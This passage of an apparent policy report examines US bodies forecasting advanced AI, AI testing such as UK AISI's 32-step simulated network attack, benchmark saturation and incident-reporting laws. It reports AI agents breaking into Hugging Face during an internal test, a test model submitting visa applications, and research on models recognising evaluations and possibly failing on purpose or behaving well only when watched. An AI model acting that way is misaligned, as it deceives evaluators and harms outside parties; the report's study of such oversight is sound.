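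The committee's remaining duties are about the Pentagon itself. It must work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders, and write a strategy for adopting it. The strategy has to cover limits on use, people's ability to override a system, the money and staff required, and "measurable goals" that can guide budgets.

The deputy secretary must send the findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must also publish the main report, which must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. All the section's requirements end on 31 December 2027.

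### How the text changed in Congress

The provision grew from *Senate Bill 2604* (US Senate, 2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. The bill called the body the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee and defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks.

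The enacted version mentions AGI repeatedly but does not define it. The bill's definition was loose, because "potential" and "most" were open to dispute, but it would have given the committee and its readers a common starting point. The committee now has to choose a definition, as NAIAC did, and a cautious committee could choose one so demanding that AGI looks too distant to plan for. Congress could have prevented this by requiring the committee to state which definition it used, without permanently fixing one.

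Other changes made the law better suited to forecasting. Rounds had asked for an analysis of the "current trajectory" of AI, which a summary of recent progress could have satisfied. The enacted text calls for a forecast. The bill also assumed that adversaries were working "towards the goal" of AGI. The law covers their uses of AI in general, with AGI as one possibility, so the committee can report that a rival is more interested in cheap drones than in AGI.

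The strategy for adopting AGI also changed. The bill called for it to cover purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees as possible ways to pay for adoption. The final text dropped these and added governance, human override and the effects on commanders. It also requires the committee to meet at least once every three months, which the bill did not. The membership, report date and end date stayed the same.

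### Whether the committee has met

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had formed the committee by the April deadline or that the committee had met. This is weak evidence that the department missed the deadline, because the law doesn't require it to announce the committee's formation or meetings. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

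Section 1533 of the same act creates a separate Pentagon team to assess the AI models the department uses, and it requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each major step, starting with the team's formation. If Congress had included a similar requirement in section 1535, it would have known by May whether the committee existed.

Even a committee formed on time might meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no dedicated staff or budget, and its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the department. Basumallik and colleagues expect members to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. More hopefully, they also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up its work on software and autonomous systems.

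The committee's forecast is due in January 2027, but the team under section 1533 has until June 2027 to produce a standard method for assessing models, and until 1 January 2028, the day after the committee ends, to apply it to the department's major systems. Unless the team finishes early, the committee will have to forecast future systems without the department's own assessment of its present ones, though it could borrow results from elsewhere, such as CAISI.

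By law, the president's budget request is due on the first Monday of February, which in 2027 is the day after the committee's report. The findings can influence that request only if the members pass them to the budget office beforehand, which is possible because the department's chief financial officer sits on the committee. Otherwise, the first request they could influence is the following year's, although Congress could use the report sooner, when it writes the next defence act.

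### The Super Intelligence Force and its 120 days

Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. His Truth Social post set no timeline and mentioned no powers, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Press reports of a draft or reported charter soon gave a period of 120 days but did not make clear when it began.

The 120-day period began on 15 October, when the group held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Gold and Stan, 2026) counts from the charter's adoption, which makes the report due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it due on 1 February. The charter allows the White House to extend the work or move it to an agency, so neither date is as firm as the one in section 1535.

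Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Michael's post also gives him a seat on the committee under section 1535, and Hegseth, who was supposed to establish that committee, is a member of the Force. The two reports are due twelve days apart, so the officials involved in both could make sure the reports rest on the same forecast. They could also save effort by using the same conclusions in both, but Congress and the president would then lose the benefit of a second opinion.

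At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and what the White House called "model control and accountability". The third is the broadest, and the one where a forecast would help most, because a control that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The council's findings must arrive well before 12 February to inform the Force's own report.

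Clayton called the meeting "very good". The participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account carried by NDTV.

### An early-warning protocol for developers

The Force has also promised to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Michael is to design the system, which could outlast the Force's report.

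The last phrase on the list matters more than it seems to. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. This involved no break-in, so a company that read the protocol narrowly might decide it had nothing to report. Yet strange behaviour in testing can reveal a capability, or a failure of control, that no benchmark was designed to detect. The protocol's designers will have to describe such cases clearly enough that companies know when to call, without asking them to report every minor error.

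Warnings of this kind would also give officials better evidence for assessing AI, but officials would need to interpret it carefully. The number of reports might double in a year because models had become more dangerous, because more people used them, or because companies had learned how to file them. To tell which, the government would need to know how much companies had used and tested their models, as well as how often something went wrong.

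The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate slow reporting, weak fixes or attempts to dodge the blame, Stan reports. The charter is milder. It directs the Force to review existing channels for reporting incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Officials said industry would remain the primary vehicle for managing risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. For now, the Force has no rule of its own requiring companies to disclose jailbreaks.

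A warning from these officials might still carry weight. The Force plans a coordination committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that includes the Justice Department and the FTC, which can both bring cases under existing law. Trump has said he wants to find bad conduct this way. But prosecutors usually need a victim or a false statement, and a near miss inside a laboratory may involve neither.

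### The December meeting with companies

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of six companies that had signed the September accord on internal controls and outside audits: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, and until then it had lacked dates for some of its main steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced:

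- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls that keep models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

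All of these dates fall before the Force's deadline, so its report can record which companies met them, but it will contain little evidence of whether the controls work. An auditor hired in late December would have about six weeks to examine a company's systems before 12 February, and the published commitments do not require the companies to give the government the auditors' findings.

The participants also discussed cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. AI companies had recently made discoveries in this field, and the White House repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This capability assessment could matter to every bank and ministry, but readers cannot judge it from a single sentence. "Immediate" leaves open what the government expects in two years, and a bank may need longer than that to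 replace its encryption.

### Who controls the findings

| | National Security Commission on AI | AI Futures Steering Committee | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Congress, 2018 | Congress, 2025 | President, 2026 |
| Members | Appointees, mostly from outside government | Pentagon leaders | Senior officials, with some outside participants |
| Report due | March 2021, after an extension | 31 January 2027 | 12 February 2027, unless extended |
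| Report goes to | President and Congress | Defence committees of Congress | President and his chief of staff |
| Publication | Required, except for classified material | Required for the unclassified part | No requirement reported |
| Anyone obliged to act on it | No | No | No |

The three bodies differ more than the last row shows. The Pentagon committee's members run the department that will follow its strategy, so they can carry out much of it without asking anyone. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and it reports to a president who can sign an order the same day. The commission could rely only on persuasion and its allies in Congress, though these had some effect.

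The Pentagon committee has limited independence because it will have to judge risks under a Secretary who has already taken a position on them. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend. A committee of his subordinates could conclude otherwise, but publishing that conclusion would take some courage.

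The Force has a similar problem. Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI before the group began a study that is supposed to weigh regulation. David Sacks is an outside participant in the Force and co-chairs the council that will write its risk report. The council's members include the heads of Nvidia and Meta, two of the companies that signed the accord. None of this makes the report wrong, and people who run AI companies know things that nobody else does. But it is a good reason to publish the evidence along with the conclusions.

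It is uncertain whether the public will see either. The 1972 law on advisory committees exempts groups made up only of federal officials, and the White House may consider the Force exempt. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are listed as external participants, and a court might have to decide whether that makes them members. The lawsuit against the earlier commission took about eight months to produce the ruling that opened its meetings, but the Force has only four months.

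### Speed against staying power

The best argument for these bodies is that AI changes faster than governments usually study it. TechRadar, which is otherwise critical of the Force, suggests that a group with 120 days may be more useful than a commission that spends years on a report "about models that nobody uses anymore". The national security commission finished its work in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and many of the questions officials now have are about systems of that type.

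Supporters also cite the need for coordination. A cyberattack by an AI agent may concern the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the FTC at once, and a company that discovers one needs to know whom to call. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign that the technology was getting attention at the highest level. Clayton compares the task to financial regulation, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed models of risk in dialogue with the industry. But those regulators had legal powers to use when the dialogue failed, which makes the comparison less reassuring than he may intend.

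Despite his praise, Warner shared most critics' objection, saying in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody yet knew what authority the new role would have or whether it would cover safety standards and reviews of the most advanced models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether the Force would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. The complaint about the Pentagon committee is that Congress gave it six large duties and no money.

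These criticisms are fair, but more power and money would not fix the weakness of a single deadline. Four months is enough to agree on an emergency telephone number and a list of things to report, but the Force may have disbanded before anyone can check its forecasts. The Pentagon committee at least continues for eleven months after its report, though it is not required to deliver anything in that time. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to use letters, hearings and briefings to keep the committee working through that period, and to consider including regular briefings in similar laws in future.

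The reviews also don't have to inform the national research plan. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to send its findings to the defence committees, and the Force sends its own to the White House. The interagency committee that must update the plan under the 2020 Act may read both reports, but neither body has to address that committee's questions or say which research the government should fund differently.

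## Testing current systems and getting information from developers

A forecast has to start from what AI systems can do now, and the Pentagon committee and the Super Intelligence Force will probably both get this information from a testing institute. Testers make several choices that can each change a result, even though the result looks like a plain fact by the time it reaches an official. UK AISI's test of whether an AI model can take over a company's computer network is a good example because the institute published its scores along with their limits.

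### A simulated attack, step by step

Testers first need the model, which only the developer can provide. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave UK AISI access for testing before deployment. The institute later received a newer version of the model.

The testers then chose the tasks. UK AISI already had a set of short hacking puzzles in which the model must break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from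 scouting the network to gaining full control of it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can see how far a failed attack got.

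Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may fail because it lacks a skill, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. UK AISI gave the models standard hacking software and a simple program that let them reason, issue a command, read the result and continue. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expects that it would have done better with more tokens, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

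For scoring, the testers counted the steps each attempt completed and the attempts that reached the end. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do so. The newer checkpoint finished in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

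An official should look at both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts finished. A model that always got stuck at step 16 would have the same average as one that finished half its attempts and failed the rest immediately, but only the second could take over a network.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish exactly three times in about one test out of six, and exactly six times about as often, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence on its own that the newer checkpoint was better. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides stronger evidence. It focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The first checkpoint could not complete it, while the newer one did so in three of ten attempts.

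The comparison with people is less exact than the scoring. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", but it did not base this figure on timing anyone. Even for its shorter tasks, the institute has timed experts on only a little over a third and relies on estimates for the rest. If the true figure for "The Last Ones" were only ten hours, the result would still be important, because it would mean that a model can do, without help, work that takes a skilled person ten hours.

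### The sentence that reaches a minister

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can, at the least, attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody has gained access to the network. Most of the qualifications in that sentence correspond to something missing from the simulation:

- No defenders watch the network or respond to the attack.
- The network lacks defensive software that real companies often have.
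- The model loses nothing by taking actions that would set off a security alert.
- The model begins inside the network, so it does not have to break in first.

The testers also told the model to attack, so the result shows what a criminal could do with it. It provides little evidence about how often anyone will try or whether the model would attack unprompted. AI Security Institute staff could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

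The test supports helping small firms install security updates much more directly than it supports paying for new defences at a large bank. The institute's own advice was about basics such as updates, access controls and keeping logs. A summary shortened to "AI can now take over a company network" would be true of some networks, but it would mislead a minister choosing between those two measures.

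An accurate summary can also be too reassuring if it reports that a model failed without explaining why. In April, Mythos Preview failed the industrial simulation, but it got stuck in the part that resembles ordinary office computing. Its failure therefore revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, and the newer checkpoint soon passed.

### How the OECD turns results into levels

A minister responsible for schools or employment needs a much broader picture of AI than one cyber test can give. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, tried to provide one in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). It rates AI on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems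 that computers solved long ago (level 1) to AI that matches full human ability (level 5).

For each ability, experts read the benchmark results and other evidence and decide which level's description fits best, using their own judgment where good tests don't exist. They rated systems available in late 2024 at level 3 for language, level 2 for problem solving, and level 2 or 3 on every other scale. Officials can quickly see from the ratings that robots lag behind chatbots, which helps them decide where public research money might be useful.

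Assigning a level discards much of the detail. A system can improve a great deal without reaching the next level, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4, so it makes little sense to average the scales or calculate a rate of progress from them. None of the scales covers cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's skill at them would contribute to several scales without appearing clearly in any. The ratings also become outdated, as any assessment does. When the OECD published them in June 2025, they described models that were already more than six months old, and Mythos Preview came out less than a year later.

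CAISI has summarized results differently, by naming the older model that a new one resembles. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, had similar overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and similar cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. This suggests that China's best freely downloadable model was about six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in cyber.

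NIST (2026) explains that the centre's chart of American and Chinese models uses a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker of two models solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Few ministers would want the chart. Most would understand a gap of six months between the models, but they would learn little from that figure about what either model can do.

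### Tests that stop working

Both kinds of summary depend on tests that still separate strong models from weak ones, and good tests now become too easy quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch.

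The two scores are not strictly comparable because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch published the corrected set in June 2026, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early scores may have been too low because the answer key was wrong, but corrections could hardly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. An advisory body that reports every three years, like NAIAC, could miss the entire period in which such a test is useful.

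UK AISI's tests have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the institute's main cyber set on every attempt, even with a tight limit on tokens, so the set can no longer measure how much more the model can do. METR, an American research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has reached a similar limit with its own tests. UK AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond, which would make its tests harder and more realistic. Building them takes time and skilled staff, and an institute with a fixed budget may have to replace a test sooner than it planned.

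Faulty questions can instead make models look weaker than they are. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can repair real software, and for a time most developers reported their models' scores on it. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having programmers screen out bad problems from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI announced the results of an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs.

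About 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had errors, so a perfect programmer could have failed around 16% of the test. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful, and it has since audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. An official who took the levelling-off of scores on SWE-bench Verified as a slowdown in AI would have been misled by the test's errors.

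An AI agent can produce the correct final result and still make a serious mistake along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is right, so they would miss such a mistake. Testers can read the full record of the agent's actions, but this costs far more than checking an answer, and there is still no standard way to do it.

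### Models that recognise a test

Testers assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) checked whether models can tell the two apart. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate how likely each was to come from a test.

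The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one of each at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. The study used models from 2025, and more capable ones may well do better.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it. If it does act differently, it might fail on purpose to hide an ability in a test of skill, such as UK AISI's network attack, or behave well in a test of conduct only because it expects to be watched. Mythos Preview completed the network attack, so it did not hide all of its ability to attack networks. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have failed on purpose. A government that judges a model safe because it failed such a test should want evidence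 that the model was trying.

### Models that no government has seen

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and some of the most serious incidents have happened during that period. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test used an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week, according to a letter from ten members of Congress described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

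The letter concludes that the government cannot rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. This is a good argument, but the week's delay shows that a duty to report would not have been enough, because OpenAI could not have reported an incident it had not noticed. To get an earlier warning, the government would have needed to know about the test itself or to require better monitoring of it.

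A law can easily miss this period. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident. But the bill as introduced covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside "structured testing". It might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

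### What developers must tell governments

CAISI's voluntary agreements give it access to unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* In return, the companies get skilled outside testing and a good relationship with the government. But a company can decline to renew its agreement, and is most likely to do so when a finding might delay a profitable release.

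President Trump's order of June 2026 adds another voluntary arrangement. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, and officials use classified benchmarks of cyber skill to decide which models qualify. The order rules out any compulsory licence. A month would be enough to run the network attack several times, but probably not to build a new test if the model solved the existing ones.

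The White House had completed its AI testing framework by early August but did not publish it. That month, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how the government decides to restrict a model, after the government had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. They argued that sudden restrictions from a secret process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Semafor published Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

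Keeping the benchmarks secret seems reasonable, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But the public should probably know which agencies take part, what they do with a worrying result and how a company can challenge it.

The United States briefly made reporting compulsory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any training run, planned or under way, that would use more than $10^{26}$ computing operations in total. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and the steps they took to prevent theft of their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

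The threshold would have become a less reliable guide as training grew more efficient, a problem the Ada Lovelace Institute had foreseen. But companies know roughly how much computing power a training run will need before they start it, when there is no model to test yet. Reports of planned runs would therefore have been useful for forecasting, but no federal reporting requirement has replaced the earlier one.

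Some states have partly filled the gap. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing severe risks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which covers the period before release. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Mondaq, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models.

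The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and places heavier duties on those whose models exceed a computing threshold. A request can get precise answers, but officials first need to know what to ask. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can require access to the model and evaluate it. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

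| Route | What the government can learn | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | How an unreleased model performs in the centre's own tests | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Cyber skills of a model, up to 30 days before wider release | No |
| US order of October 2023 | Planned and current training runs, safety test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| California | Risk plans, incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Yes |
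| New York | Incidents, within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Independent auditors' yearly findings | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Documents on request, then the Commission's own evaluation | Yes |

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, one of several bills in Congress that would create new federal duties, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Reportable cases include evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the most serious cases, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. The bill comes closer than the state laws to giving planners an early warning, because a company would have to report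 a capability before it caused harm.

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to require testing of AI models before release. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, and possibly 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

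The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and reviews by independent organisations, but as introduced it would also prevent states from adding certain duties. Trahan is now revising it to keep stricter state laws and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

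### The American testing centre in late 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to do much of the work in any larger American testing scheme. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it the CAISI name and told it to pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing for security, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). After the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

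Some of the centre's present duties can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and studies of foreign models for hidden weaknesses. It also lists protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, the finding would give those governments an argument for regulation.

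The centre's budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Published comparisons put UK AISI's budget at roughly $60 million to $80 million. The gap affects what each can test, because specialists must build realistic simulations and replace them when models improve. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in July that the centre needed more money to recruit people who could earn much more at private companies.

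The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's dispute with Anthropic. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, had left and that Arvind Raman had become acting director. By November the centre still had no permanent director. Raman also runs NIST, the standards agency, so he can give the centre only part of his attention.

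Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials behind the June halt in publication, which was to last while agencies put the president's new order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the halt partly as a contest for control. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the centre already did. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, lobbied to preserve the centre's powers.

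Despite the halt, NIST published the assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, more than a month after the instruction. The comparison favoured American companies. If the centre publishes results about Chinese models but keeps those about American ones private, readers will get a distorted picture of where the risks are. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

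### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

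Supporters of the change argue that it would bring the tests closer to the people who make decisions. A White House official said the centre's leaders had to be moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others think the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. The export controls on Anthropic's models support the first argument, because the centre's tests had little influence on them. Testers working near the president's advisers might at least have had a chance to explain what the results meant.

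Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also worries that treating AI safety as a national security matter will justify secrecy and divert attention from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The White House has a political stake in the success of American AI companies and in its decision to let them regulate themselves, so an unwelcome test result could embarrass it.

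The critics' case would be weaker if the centre still published its work regularly, because outside experts could then check whether the public version matched the evidence, even if officials had heard the results early. The centre now publishes little and has no permanent director, so its staff have few ways to resist pressure, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether there is any. No public reporting shows that officials have altered a finding.

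### The bill to put the centre into law

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so an administration could close or reorganise it without new legislation. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would formally authorise it and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors.

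The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) keeps testing voluntary and gives the director no power to regulate. The centre could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. Companies would therefore have less reason to withhold unfavourable results. But if the centre learned from a company that a model was dangerous, a state regulator would have to find its own evidence before acting.

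The bill would also make publication optional (the director "may" release an assessment), so it would not prevent another halt like the one in June. It does offer an alternative to moving staff into the White House. The centre would remain at NIST, but its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office.

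Each year the Secretary of Commerce would also have to send two congressional committees a report on new AI capabilities that could affect national or economic security, including both those that systems have now and those the director expects them to "plausibly possess in the upcoming years". The report would be due within 90 days of the president's budget request, early enough to influence that year's spending decisions. The wording requires no dates or probabilities, and "plausibly" could cover almost anything. Still, a yearly report would get much less out of date between editions than NAIAC's, which is due every three years, and the people writing it would have their own test results.

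The committee approved an amendment that adds research done by AI to the trends the centre must follow, according to the House Science Committee's account of the meeting. This could help forecasters, because past trends might be a poor guide if AI speeds up AI research.

The main dispute was over money. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the present budget, and lets the Secretary use special hiring powers for up to 15 technical experts. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew that proposal and another to lift the limit on experts. Roll Call reported that he admitted nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want it to endanger the bill. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

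The bill's latest recorded step is still the committee's 29–0 vote in June. A separate Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also put the centre into law and dates from February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the wider package of AI bills before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill that has not become law by then expires. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and they supported H.R. 9363 in committee, so its sponsors could probably revive it by introducing it again. The centre would meanwhile continue without a law of its own.

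## Projecting measured trends

Extrapolation is the most direct way to turn capability assessments into a forecast. Testers measure a series of models in the same way over several years, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to a future date. This assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace, and that the test will still measure the same skill when models are much better at it. METR's widely shared series on the length of tasks that AI can complete has cast doubt on both assumptions.

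### How METR measures a time horizon

METR researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. This time indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people do.

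METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long they take. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years' experience but little knowledge of the specific project. A two-hour task is therefore two hours' work for a new hire, and perhaps much less for someone who already knows the code.

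The model then tries each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to these results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (m/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success and $m$ is the time a person needs for the task. METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to best fit the model's results. When $m$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

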